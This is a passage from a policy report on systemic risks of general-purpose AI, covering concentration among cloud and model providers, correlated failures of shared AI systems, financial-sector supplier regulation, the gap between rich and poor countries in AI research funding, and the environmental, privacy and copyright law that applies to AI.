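The European Commission also concluded in 2024 that Microsoft had not acquired control of OpenAI. These outcomes reflect merger law more than the state of the market. An authority can usually step in when one company gains control of another, or at least a certain degree of influence over it. A cloud company can profit from a developer's growth through a minority stake and a supply contract without gaining that much influence. In April 2024, the CMA counted more than 90 partnerships and investments involving the same few large technology companies, but it had to judge each deal separately.

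Authorities and courts have had more effect where they could act against a company's conduct. In 2024, a US judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in online search. In September 2025, the same judge barred Google from exclusive contracts for distributing its Gemini app, to prevent it from dominating AI assistants with the methods that had protected its search engine, and ordered it to share some search data with competitors. The Justice Department had originally wanted Google to sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic, but dropped the request in March 2025. Google appealed against the ruling in January 2026.

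The European Commission opened an investigation in December 2025 into Meta's rules for WhatsApp, which shut out other companies' AI assistants. In November 2025, it had begun to examine whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should come under the Digital Markets Act, a law that imposes extra duties on the most powerful digital platforms. In the UK, the panel investigating cloud services for the Competition and Markets Authority recommended in July 2025 that the authority consider special rules for the same two companies.

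The cloud-switching rules in the EU's Data Act are less well known but deal most directly with dependence. Since September 2025, cloud providers have had to help customers move to a competitor, and from January 2027 they may no longer charge for the switch. This measure is "enforceable" on the coverage scale. A developer that can change its cloud supplier cheaply is better placed to negotiate with that supplier, although the measure will not reduce the cost of training a model.

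None of this shows that governments know how to make the AI market less concentrated. Easier switching and a ban on exclusive contracts keep the market open to new companies, but those companies still face the same costs.

### How shared systems fail together

A market with many healthy competitors can still have a single point of failure if they all rely on the same cloud region or software.

Suppose ten hospitals each use an AI system to decide which patients need attention first. They could use ten independent systems or share one, and each system fails on 1% of days.

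| On any given day | Ten independent systems | One shared system |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of hospitals affected | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one is affected | about 9.6% | 1% |
| Chance that all ten are affected | 10⁻²⁰ | 1% |

Both cases average 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 hospital problems per day. With independent systems, some hospital has a problem about every tenth day and can send urgent patients to a neighbour. All ten fail together with a probability of 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, which is practically never. With one shared system, a problem occurs only about every hundred days, but it hits all ten hospitals at once, so no neighbour can help.

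An administrator who looks only at one hospital's record would see no difference between the two arrangements, and may even prefer the shared system because it is cheaper and the staff can learn from each other. Good decisions by individual hospitals can therefore produce a fragile system overall.

Buying from different developers does not make the systems independent if they share an underlying component. If the ten hospitals use ten different models that all run in the same data centre, and that data centre fails on 0.1% of days, the chance that all ten go down together on a given day is at least 0.1%. That is 10¹⁷ times higher than if they failed independently. In October 2025 a fault in Amazon's data centres in Virginia disrupted apps and websites around the world, including those of several British banks.

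#### Different models make the same mistakes

A shared error can be worse than an outage because it is harder to notice. The system keeps running and gives the same wrong answer everywhere.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking at random among the wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but larger and more accurate models also made similar mistakes when they came from different companies and had different designs.

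Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve. Likely reasons include similar training data and methods. Both studies used test questions with known answers, so they cannot show how often models fail together in a hospital or a bank.

These findings make it less useful to have one AI model check another. A hospital, for example, could have a second model check the first and alert a doctor whenever the two disagree. But if the models agree in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, the doctor gets no alert about those shared errors. A second supplier therefore protects the hospital better against an outage than against bad advice.

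Open-weight models have a similar limitation. A hospital that runs a copy on its own computers can keep using it if the developer's servers fail or the developer goes bankrupt. But every copy has the same flaws, and each hospital has to install any correction itself.

Shared systems can also lead to worse decisions without malfunctioning. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed mathematically that employers who all rank job applicants with the same algorithm can make worse hires overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than each employer's own judgement. If the algorithm underrates a good applicant, every employer rejects her, whereas one of them would probably have spotted her if they had used separate methods.

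The Report's experts found no established method for modelling how the failure of an AI system would spread through a society. The ten-hospital calculation works because it assumes the failure rates and leaves out everything else. In reality, a failed hospital system delays ambulances, which affects other hospitals, and nobody has data on most of these links. Without such a method, it is hard to tell which shared systems most need a backup. The experts mentioned technical standards, audits and reporting duties as ways to make individual models fail less often, but warned that these are costly and complex.

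### What financial regulators require

The financial sector has the most developed rules on shared suppliers. Regulators wrote them mainly with cloud computing in mind, but the rules can also cover AI.

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers, report serious incidents and test their systems. Before signing a contract for an important function, they have to consider whether they would depend too heavily on one supplier. They also need a plan for leaving that supplier. These duties apply to AI services much as they do to payment systems.

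A single bank can't see how many others use the same supplier, so DORA also lets EU authorities designate some suppliers as critical and oversee them directly. When deciding which suppliers are critical, the authorities consider how a large failure at the supplier would affect financial stability, how many important institutions rely on it and how easily those institutions could replace it. A critical supplier that refuses to cooperate with an investigation can face daily penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months.

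The first list, from November 2025, contained 19 suppliers. It included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, along with IBM, Oracle and SAP, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Mistral AI. The authorities can therefore supervise much of the infrastructure through which banks use AI. For example, a bank that uses Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's cloud has a contract with a designated supplier. But if Claude gives bad advice, the cause lies with Anthropic, which is not on the list.

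The UK has a similar regime for "critical third parties". Since January 2025, regulators have been able to set rules for these companies, including requirements to test how they would cope with severe disruption and to report incidents promptly. The rules bind a company only once the Treasury has designated it. By January 2026 the Treasury had designated none, and that month the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the delay and called for AI and cloud providers to be designated by the end of the year. It also wanted regulators to run stress tests based on an AI-related market shock. On the coverage scale, the EU regime is "enforceable" for the suppliers on its list, while the UK regime was not yet enforceable against any company, although the legal powers existed.

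International work on this dependence has consisted of analysis. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the major economies, published a report on AI in November 2024. It named dependence on a few suppliers as one of the main vulnerabilities. Another was that many firms might use similar models and data, and so buy or sell the same assets simultaneously, which could crash the market even if no system broke down. A second report, in October 2025, covered how authorities could monitor these dependencies and found that most authorities were still at an early stage of doing so. The FSB can recommend rules to its members but cannot impose them.

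Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the FSB, gave a sharper warning at the end of August 2026. He said new AI models were a growing threat to the global economy and that countries needed to strengthen their cybersecurity and fix dangerous vulnerabilities, according to Euronews' *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns* (2026).

Better cybersecurity makes a shared system less likely to fail but does not change what happens when it does. If the ten hospitals halved their common system's failure rate to 0.5%, all ten would still be disrupted at the same time on almost two days a year. To prevent that, some of them would need a different system, or staff who can do the work without one.

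Hospitals have fewer such protections than banks. EU cybersecurity law requires them to manage risks from their suppliers, but it doesn't provide for direct oversight of critical suppliers, as DORA does for banks. The British government introduced a bill in November 2025 that would let regulators designate critical suppliers to essential services, including healthcare.

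## What has been agreed about countries that cannot afford AI research?

The AI summits have produced more text about some countries being unable to afford AI research than about any other systemic risk, and a little money has followed. Most of that money helps people in poorer countries use AI or adapt existing models. No summit pledge would let a poor country develop its own leading model.

### How the divide makes countries dependent

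In 2023, developers in the United States made 56% of the world's notable general-purpose models. The Report's experts attribute this AI R&D divide mainly to the rising cost of computing power.

The cost of training a leading model has grown two- to threefold every year for eight years and could pass $1 billion by 2027. At that pace, it rises 8- to 27-fold in three years. If a national laboratory had just enough money to train today's leading model, the same amount would cover at most an eighth of the cost of training a leading model three years later.

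Researchers in poorer countries tend to start from an open-weight model trained by a company elsewhere. These models make more mistakes in non-Western languages because their training data includes relatively little text in them. Legal restrictions can also limit what researchers may build. Researchers often have to find a partner in a richer country for experiments that need more computing power.

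Skilled people are scarce, and the causes begin long before university. About 70% of children in low- and middle-income countries can't read and understand a simple text by the age of ten, according to an estimate in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026). Many universities there have added AI courses but lack the computers and specialised teachers for advanced ones. Students who succeed anyway often move to countries with an established AI industry, which makes it harder for new laboratories at home to find staff. India is a partial exception, as its concentration of AI talent has grown by 263% since 2016.

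A country without developers also has little say over the technology. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) argues that rich countries, especially those with dominant AI companies, set the norms for AI, while poorer ones struggle to regulate it and remain consumers. Hospitals and farms that keep few digital records make this worse by leaving gaps in the data a developer could train on.

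Poorer countries contribute to AI development through what researchers call ghost work. People collect, clean and label training data or rate models' answers, usually on short contracts with few protections. Some have to look at graphic material, which can cause post-traumatic stress disorder. The platforms that hire them leave when they find cheaper labour elsewhere. The work brings in wages, but companies abroad own the finished models, and workers don't learn how to train a model by labelling pictures.

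#### Outsourced work

Inequality between countries can also grow if companies in rich countries, which tend to adopt AI earlier, automate work they used to send abroad. A London bank might send its customer calls to Manila because wages are lower there. Once software can answer most of the calls, sending them abroad saves less, and the bank may prefer to run the software at home.

One study cited in the Report found that this is most likely to affect countries where many people work in outsourced services such as customer support, copywriting and online piecework. But AI could make skilled workers in poorer countries more productive, so that they compete for remote jobs with better-paid people in rich ones. The experts did not know which effect would be larger. Neither the Paris Statement nor the New Delhi Declaration mentions outsourced work.

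### What has changed since the Report

The gap in development has probably widened. According to Bengio and colleagues, the United States produced 64.5% of notable models in 2024 and China 24.2%, which leaves about 11% for all other countries. The American share of 56% for 2023 covered general-purpose models, so a change in what was counted may explain part of the increase. Bengio and colleagues also saw some relief for scientists in open models and early experiments with training a model on computers in several places, but the overall cost of training at the frontier was still rising.

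The gap in use has widened too. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) estimates that 27.5% of working-age people in the Global North (roughly, the rich countries) used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 15.4% in the Global South, a gap 1.5 percentage points wider than in the second half of 2025. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) also describes a widening gap but relies on Microsoft's research for this, so it is not a second measurement.

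Microsoft's researchers traced the gap to unequal access to the internet, electricity and basic digital skills, according to The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026). Better or cheaper models would not solve these problems. The Report estimated that basic electricity and internet networks for a country like Nigeria would cost billions of dollars.

### Using, adapting and developing AI

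In New Delhi, governments wrote of enabling all countries to "develop, adopt and deploy AI", as if these went together. They have very different prices:

- Using AI means applying a finished product, as a clinic does when its nurses consult a chatbot. It takes electricity, an internet connection or a suitable device, and some training.
- Adapting a model means taking one that exists and training it further for a local purpose, such as answering farmers' questions in Kikuyu. This takes engineers, local data and a moderate amount of computing power.
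- Developing a leading model takes thousands or tens of thousands of specialised chips, which cost $20,000 to $30,000 each in late 2024, and researchers who know how to use them.

A country can lead in developing AI without leading in using it. The United States develops most of the notable models but ranked 21st in Microsoft's comparison of AI use, with 31.3% of working-age people using AI. The United Arab Emirates ranked first, at 70.1%.

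The International AI Safety Report concluded that attempts to close the AI R&D divide "have not been successful". Technology companies had paid for training across Africa, Latin America and Asia, but there was no evidence that this increased the number of significant models from those regions. It was also unclear whether new data centres would attract experts or go unused for lack of them.

That judgement is about developing models. A training course may fail by that standard and still help thousands of people use AI at work. Some evidence suggests that better adaptation leads to wider use. Microsoft found that AI use was accelerating in Asia, most of all in South Korea, Thailand and Japan, partly because models had improved in Asian languages. But two of those countries are rich and Microsoft sells AI, so the finding is weak evidence of what would happen in Malawi.

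### The platform launched in Paris

The Paris Statement's first priority was "promoting AI accessibility to reduce digital divides", in the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada. The main step towards it was the Public Interest AI Platform. The statement doesn't list the platform's founding members or give a budget, but its description of the platform fits Current AI, a non-profit partnership that began work at the Paris summit.

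Current AI's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025) announced $400 million from the French government, the AI Collaborative (part of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropy) and others, including Google, Salesforce and the MacArthur Foundation. The governments of Germany, Finland, Chile and Nigeria were also due to contribute, according to Inquirer's *11 tech bosses back launch of 'public interest' AI partnership*. The partnership aimed to raise $2.5 billion over five years, according to Fortune's *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation* (2025).

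Current AI had just over $400 million in commitments by July 2026, including €100 million from France, according to The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind*. That was little more than it had started with almost a year and a half earlier. In June, it awarded its first grants, giving $3.2 million, or 0.8% of the total, to four organisations in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon. They are working on datasets for more than 50 African languages, tools that keep Indigenous communities' data in their own territory, and ways to audit AI systems.

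Asked whether $3.2 million could make a difference, Current AI's chief executive, Ayah Bdeir, replied, "Scale is not always the measure." Besides making grants, Current AI worked with an Indian government language unit to build a pocket-sized device that runs AI in 22 Indian languages without an internet connection. The device helps people whom poor infrastructure would otherwise exclude. Ten organisations also assembled an open-source chatbot for Current AI in seven weeks.

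Bdeir's point about languages is reasonable, since a good dataset can be useful to every later developer and costs little compared with a model. But Current AI also wants to offer a free public alternative to commercial AI, from chips to apps, and scale matters a great deal for that goal.

The Paris passage rates as "promised" on the coverage scale for the AI R&D divide, because the founding members committed to a specific action and carried it out. The rating applies to helping countries adapt models.

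Ten countries, including France, Germany, India, Nigeria and Switzerland, endorsed a separate charter on public-interest AI, according to MLex's *Paris charter on public-interest AI, open models endorsed by ten nations* (2025). They gave themselves until 30 June 2025 to identify what they would contribute.

### The voluntary platforms noted in New Delhi

The New Delhi Declaration lists more initiatives on access to AI than the Paris Statement but commits its signers to them less firmly. In the text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, the signers took note of the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, a framework for promoting access to "foundational AI resources" and supporting local innovation. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India, reported that 25 countries and international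 organisations had endorsed the Charter. At least 67 of the declaration's 92 endorsers therefore took note of the Charter without endorsing it. The 25 that endorsed it do not have to share any chips or datasets.

Another initiative, the Global AI Impact Commons, is an online collection of AI projects that have worked. Each entry lists a project's results and the money, staff and technology it needed, so that officials elsewhere can judge whether to copy it. One example is Adalat AI, a system for Indian courts that is now being tested in African countries with a similar legal tradition. Singh and colleagues thought the collection could become unreliable without permanent staff and stable funding. They also suggested adding failed projects, which would make it more useful to a ministry deciding what to buy.

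The International Network of AI for Science Institutions, which sounds closest to AI research, is meant to help scientists use AI in their own fields. Its members are to pool their research capabilities across regions. A biologist in Dhaka might gain access to a model that predicts protein structures but still have no means of training one.

Many of the countries with the most at stake did not sign either text. Of Africa's 54 countries, seven signed in Paris, and the ministry listed 12 as having endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. The African Union Commission signed in Paris on its own behalf. Nigeria and South Africa signed in Paris but are not on the New Delhi list.

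#### Tests in more languages

The companies' promise in New Delhi to test their models in neglected languages is firmer because 13 named developers made it. The tests should show governments and customers where a model is unreliable, which is useful to know before relying on it in a clinic, for example.

The promise to test models does not require developers to improve them. A developer could test its model in Hausa, find that it performs badly and leave it as it is. For the AI R&D divide, the promise therefore rates as "studied or advised", as does the same companies' promise to publish data on how people use AI.

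Better language support is also not always welcome in the form companies provide. Bdeir said that large companies build multilingual models to expand their market, and that for some Indigenous languages, missionaries' Bible translations had become training data before the communities consented. In the Carnegie India collection, Charukeshi Bhatt argued for investing earlier, in the people who write, record and digitise a language.

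A grant programme called LINGUA Africa funds projects that adapt AI to local needs, many of them led by African organisations. The Masakhane African Languages Hub runs it with the Gates Foundation, Microsoft and Google's philanthropic arm. The programme chose 26 projects from more than 800 applications, each eligible for up to $250,000, according to Brittle Paper's *Masakhane Names 26 Grantees for LINGUA Africa* (2026). Microsoft's list of winners includes a Somali language model for legal texts, a spoken advice service for Kenyan farmers and an open collection of Tanzanian Sign Language. The projects did not come out of the New Delhi promise, and the companies and foundation that pay for them do so voluntarily.

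### The United Nations' search for money

The UN has come closest to putting a price on the problem. In September 2024, an advisory body recommended a Global Fund for AI to "put a floor under the AI divide", and member states asked the Secretary-General to propose ways of financing such work. The result, the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), sorts countries into five tiers, which correspond fairly well to the three aims:

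| Tier | What countries can do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Very little; connections and electricity are unreliable and expertise is minimal |
| 1 | Try out AI in fields such as health and farming, with basic computing power |
| 2 | Adopt AI more systematically, with national data centres and some start-ups |
| 3 | Use AI widely in business and government |
| 4 | Develop large models and contribute to leading research |

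The fund would start with $1 billion to $3 billion and concentrate on countries in tier 0. Over two to four years, it would help a group of countries reach tier 1 by giving them a minimum of computing power, data, skills and the ability to reuse existing models. That would serve the first two aims. Countries in tier 4 are expected to raise money from private investors.

Such a fund has an advantage over separate projects because it can provide computers and training together, which makes a country less likely to waste either. The Report's experts worried that computers might stand unused without trained people, and people who train without computers tend to leave. The UN also proposed paying part of the money only when a country meets agreed targets, as the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria does. Publishing the results would supply some of the missing evidence on what works.

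Raising the money is harder. Under one proposal, technology companies would donate 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. Collecting $3 billion at those rates would require $6 trillion to $30 trillion in transactions. The UN compared the idea to a charge on airline tickets that has raised $2.5 billion for global health since 2006. At that pace, raising $3 billion would take more than 20 years.

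The UN also warned against relying on announcements, such as an African summit's resolution to set up a $60 billion AI fund. Several of the recent plans the UN reviewed did not say clearly where the money would come from. Even if the African fund covered the whole continent, 48 vulnerable countries elsewhere might get nothing.

Progress since then has consisted mostly of documents and speeches. The UN's tracker, *Objective 5.9*, lists the first milestone, submission of the financing report, as completed. UN Geneva (2026) reported that António Guterres named $3 billion as the target at the New Delhi summit in February 2026 and called it less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue. In July 2026 he said he would soon present recommendations for the fund, according to Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*. In a more modest but concrete step, more than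 20 countries had by then nominated centres for a UN-backed network to share expertise.

*From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) reports that 128 of 194 speeches at the General Assembly in September 2026 mentioned AI, compared with five in 2022, and that fair access was a frequent theme. In the Security Council that week, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned that dialogue on AI must not "drift toward global governance". He was objecting to rules, not aid, but a voluntary fund depends on willing donors, and the United States, which has the most AI companies, seems unlikely to be a leading one.

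### How the sums compare

At the New Delhi summit, the Indian conglomerate Reliance Industries pledged $110 billion over seven years to expand AI data centres in India.

| Money for poorer countries | Amount | Time in which Reliance would spend as much |
|---|---|---|
| Current AI's first grants | $3.2 million | under 2 hours |
| LINGUA Africa, if every grant is the maximum | $6.5 million | under 4 hours |
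| Commitments to Current AI | $400 million | 9 days |
| Target for the UN fund | $3 billion | 10 weeks |

Reliance has only pledged this money, and may spend it more slowly. But the comparison would be similar with other companies. Google announced a single AI hub in Visakhapatnam, India, that would cost $15 billion, five times the UN target.

India's government is also buying on this scale, with a goal of 100,000 specialised chips by the end of 2026. At the late-2024 price of $20,000 to $30,000 for a top chip, these would cost $2 billion to $3 billion, about as much as the UN hopes to raise for all the poorest countries. India can therefore realistically consider developing large models, but most countries in tier 0 can't. The UN fund would not change this, because the whole fund would pay for only three leading models if each cost $1 billion to train.

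Adapting models looks closer to affordable. The Gates Foundation's *Masakhane Research Foundation* (2025) records a grant of about $5 million over 40 months for language models and tools for the billion people who mainly speak African languages. The grant comes to half a cent per person, and one 20 times as large would equal a quarter of the funding already committed to Current AI.

| Measure | Aim it mainly serves | Progress by mid-2026 |
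|---|---|---|
| Current AI | Adapting models | $3.2 million in first grants; some finished products |
| Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | Using and adapting AI | 25 endorsers, no obligations |
| Global AI Impact Commons | Using AI | Online, without secure funding |
| Tests in more languages | Using AI | Promised by 13 companies |
| LINGUA Africa | Adapting models | 26 projects selected |
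| UN Global Fund for AI | Using and adapting AI | Proposed |

### Is access to good models enough?

None of these measures helps a poor country develop a leading model, but that may not matter, because the country can use models built elsewhere. The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, and a country that downloads one pays nothing for the training. The UN also recommends adapting open models rather than building new ones where money is short. A health ministry's money will probably do more good getting an existing model into clinics than funding a national model that is out of date by the time it is finished.

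Critics of this view reply that access leaves a country dependent on decisions made elsewhere. A ministry that uses a model on a foreign company's servers can suddenly lose access if the company raises its prices or withdraws from the country. Downloading a model reduces this dependence, but the ministry still needs chips to run it and relies on a foreign developer for the next version.

Dependence also affects income and regulation. If AI creates large profits, most will go to the companies that own the models and the computers, and cheap access does little to change that. A government with no experts of its own can't check whether a model is safe for its schools, regardless of what the model costs.

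The need to regulate AI is a good reason for countries to seek more than access to it, but they don't need a national model to do so. Engineers who can adapt a model can also test it, advise on laws and switch to a competitor when a supplier becomes unreliable. Adapting models is therefore a sensible goal for most poor countries, and one that donors could afford to fund.

The argument about income is harder to answer. A country that built its own leading model might keep some of the profits, but it would first have to catch up with companies whose costs multiply every year, and it would probably still import the chips. In the Carnegie India collection, Konark Bhandari doubted that complete independence was the right goal even for India. He recommended building up industries that other countries need, such as processor packaging and testing, and using them in negotiations.

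Smaller countries could share the cost of AI research. The Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposes regional centres with shared computing power and datasets in many languages, supported by a voluntary trust fund. The UN dialogue it was written for opened in Geneva in July 2026 with AI divides on the agenda, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). Governments have not agreed to the proposal.

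## Are the environment, privacy and copyright better covered?

The law covers privacy and copyright much better than the summit texts do. Companies that handled personal data or copied books had legal duties long before chatbots existed, and regulators and courts have applied those duties to AI. Environmental harm got more attention at the summits than privacy or copyright did, but the law mostly requires data centres to report their energy use and does little to limit it.

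| Risk | Bletchley, 2023 | Paris Statement, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 | Paris Call, 2026 | Strongest existing law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental harm | Absent | Studied or advised | Studied or advised | Absent | Enforceable for reporting and efficiency, but not for total energy use |
| Loss of privacy | Named | Absent | Absent | Absent | Enforceable |
| Copyright infringement | Absent | Named | Absent | Absent | Enforceable |

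The Paris Statement, as Digital Watch published it, mentions the protection of "intellectual property rights" once, in a list of subjects for "global reflection". It also refers to human rights law, which includes a right to privacy, but does not mention personal data. The New Delhi text, as Bhavsar reproduced it, contains nothing on either subject.

### The environment

AI needs more electricity as models grow and more people use them. Power stations that burn coal or gas emit greenhouse gases, and many power stations and data centres evaporate water for cooling. Making the chips also takes energy and water. The International AI Safety Report found that hardware and buildings can account for up to half of a model's emissions.

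AI's share of world emissions was small at the time of the International AI Safety Report. Data centres and the networks that connect them caused about 1% of energy-related greenhouse gas emissions, and AI accounted for 10% to 28% of data centres' energy use, which puts AI's share of these emissions at roughly 0.1% to 0.28%. The local effects can be much larger. In Ireland, data centres consumed over 20% of all electricity in 2023.

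The growth in energy use is the bigger concern. The energy needed for a given computation fell by about 26% a year, but the computing power used for training grew about fourfold a year. If both trends hold, the energy used for training will roughly triple every year (4 × 0.74 ≈ 3). Efficiency gains can also increase demand by making AI cheaper, which economists call a rebound effect.

Electricity demand from data centres rose 17% in 2025, and demand from AI-focused data centres rose 50%, while total electricity demand grew 3% (Jones, 2026, *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds*). The International Energy Agency (IEA) had estimated that data centres used 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, so 17% growth would bring the total to about 485. One forecast cited in the Report was for more than 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2026, which now looks far too high, even allowing for the cryptocurrency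 mining it included.

IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that electricity consumption by AI-focused data centres will triple by 2030. That is about 25% a year over five years, half the rate of 2025. The agency expects supply-chain shortages to slow construction, although money is not short. According to IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, five large technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025 and planned to invest 75% more in 2026, which would be at least $700 billion.

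#### What the summits added

The observatory that the Paris signers welcomed does exist. According to Climate Action, the IEA's executive director, Fatih Birol, announced at the summit that the observatory would open on 10 April 2025, gather data on AI's electricity needs and track uses of AI in the energy sector. Its website presents the agency's projections and examples of AI uses in the sector. The IEA also published a long report on energy and AI in April 2025 and a follow-up a year later.

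The International AI Safety Report had described a lack of reliable totals, which the IEA's work partly remedies. But the IEA cannot force companies to disclose anything, so it still has to estimate much of what it publishes.

A second initiative from Paris, the Coalition for Environmentally Sustainable AI, began with 91 partners, including 37 technology companies and ten countries. The French Ministry for Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025) says the partners joined for "dialogue and ambitious collaborative initiatives", wording that does not commit any of them to using less energy.

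In New Delhi, governments recognised voluntary principles on "resilient and efficient AI systems" and, in the same passage, hoped that affordable AI would reach more people. Both aims are reasonable, but total electricity use may well rise if AI becomes cheaper and more people use it.

Companies have made climate promises of their own, with mixed results. Google emitted 14.3 million tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2023, 48% more than in 2019, despite its goal of net-zero emissions. Many developers also buy carbon offsets, which pay for emission cuts elsewhere, but it is hard to verify that those cuts would not have happened anyway.

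#### What the law requires

EU law makes operators of data centres above 500 kilowatts report their energy and water use every year. The AI Act also requires developers to document how much energy a general-purpose model consumes, but they give this information to regulators on request and don't have to publish it.

The International AI Safety Report criticised such rules for concentrating on training. Google and Meta reported in 2022 that everyday use took 60% to 70% of the energy for their AI work. A regulator who knows only the training figure could therefore miss more than half of the total. The rules also don't separate general-purpose AI from the other work in a data centre, so regulators can't use them to tell how much of the growth general-purpose AI causes.

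Some laws go beyond reporting. Germany's Energy Efficiency Act of 2023 requires data centres opening from July 2026 to use at most 1.2 units of energy in total for every unit that goes into computing. The industry average was about 1.6, so a centre that improved from the average to the German limit would use a quarter less electricity for the same work. At the 2025 growth rate of AI-focused data centres, new demand would cancel a saving of that size in less than nine months.

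The EU also caps the total emissions of its power stations and lets them trade permits. A new data centre in the EU should therefore raise the price of permits more than it raises emissions. The United States has more than half of the world's data centre capacity but no such national cap. The electricity used by American data centres also causes almost 50% more emissions per unit than the national average.

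Cutting carbon emissions can conflict with saving water. Nuclear power emits almost no carbon but needs more cooling water than gas power. Recycling water inside a data centre takes extra energy. A law that limits only emissions or only water use could make the other worse.

### Privacy

A model can repeat personal details it memorised in training, and an assistant that looks through someone's emails or medical records to give a better answer can leak what it finds. Removing names from data doesn't fully protect people, because a model can often infer a person's drug use or sexual preferences from what remains.

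When the Report came out, no major AI company had disclosed a large leak of user data. Several exposures have happened since, including one in August 2025, when search engines were listing more than 370,000 conversations with xAI's chatbot Grok because its "share" button had put them on the open web. Other violations may stay hidden for years, since people rarely learn that a model has memorised something about them.

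#### Why data-protection law applies

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to almost any handling of information about an identifiable person, whatever the technology. A company needs a legal basis for using the information, even if it is already public. People can ask the company for a copy, or ask it to correct or erase the information, and regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover.

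In March 2023, before the first AI summit, Italy's data-protection authority used these powers to order OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. The service came back about four weeks later with clearer notices, an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training.

In the same case, OpenAI told the authority that it could not yet correct false statements about people, and offered to erase them instead. Correcting a model is harder than correcting a wrong address in a customer database, because the information the developer would need to change is spread over billions of numbers that also encode everything else the model has learned.

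Regulators have disagreed about whether a model contains personal data. Hamburg's data-protection authority argued in July 2024 that a language model stores none. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, said the answer depends on how easily someone could extract personal data from each model. If Hamburg is right, people can demand changes to the training data and to a chatbot's answers, but not to the model itself.

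The GDPR doesn't ban training on personal data either. In May 2025, a German court refused to stop Meta from training on adults' public posts, accepting that the company had a legitimate interest in doing so.

#### What the technical methods can do

Bengio and the other experts reviewed several ways to protect personal data. Each helps with part of the problem.

| Method | How it works | Main limit |
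|---|---|---|
| Cleaning the training data | Filters remove names, addresses and ID numbers | Filters miss some of them |
| Differential privacy | Random noise during training limits what a model learns about any one person | The model becomes less accurate, and the method is hard to apply to large models |
| Synthetic data | The model learns from artificial records | The more useful the records are, the more they can reveal about real people |
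| Running AI on a phone | Personal data stays on the device | Only smaller models fit, so hard tasks still go to a data centre |
| Confidential computing | Special hardware shields data during processing | Protection is incomplete |
| Machine unlearning | The developer alters a trained model to make it lose certain information | The information often remains in hidden form, and other abilities can suffer |

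Cleaning the data is the cheapest of these and works reasonably well, but it has to happen before training. After that, the only sure way to remove a person's data is to retrain the model without it. Since training a leading model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, no developer will do that for one request. Most will instead use a filter to block answers that contain the data. The filter works only on the developer's own service, not on copies of an open-weight model that other people have downloaded.

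None of these methods stops a stalker from using AI to search public posts for clues to where someone lives. The victim has to rely on legal action against the stalker, and must first find out who the stalker is.

### Copyright

Common language models have memorised sections of the Harry Potter books. Models can also produce substitutes for the works they were trained on; a newspaper, for example, may lose readers to a chatbot's summaries. The legal questions are whether copying for training needs permission, whether a model's answers infringe copyright, and whether the model itself counts as a copy.

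#### American rulings

In the United States, these cases mostly depend on fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission. Judges consider, among other things, whether the copier made something new and whether the copying harms the market for the original.

In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training on books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) explained. Anthropic settled with the authors for $1.5 billion. AP (2026) reported that another judge approved the settlement in July 2026. It pays about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, and authors or publishers had claimed 91% of them.

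The payment compensates for piracy and does not set a price for training. Under Alsup's ruling, a developer could buy a second-hand book for a few dollars, scan it and train on it without paying the author.

In the same week, another judge ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, mainly because the authors had not proved that the market for their work had suffered. The judge thought authors with better evidence would often win. Both decisions depended on the facts of each case, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026).

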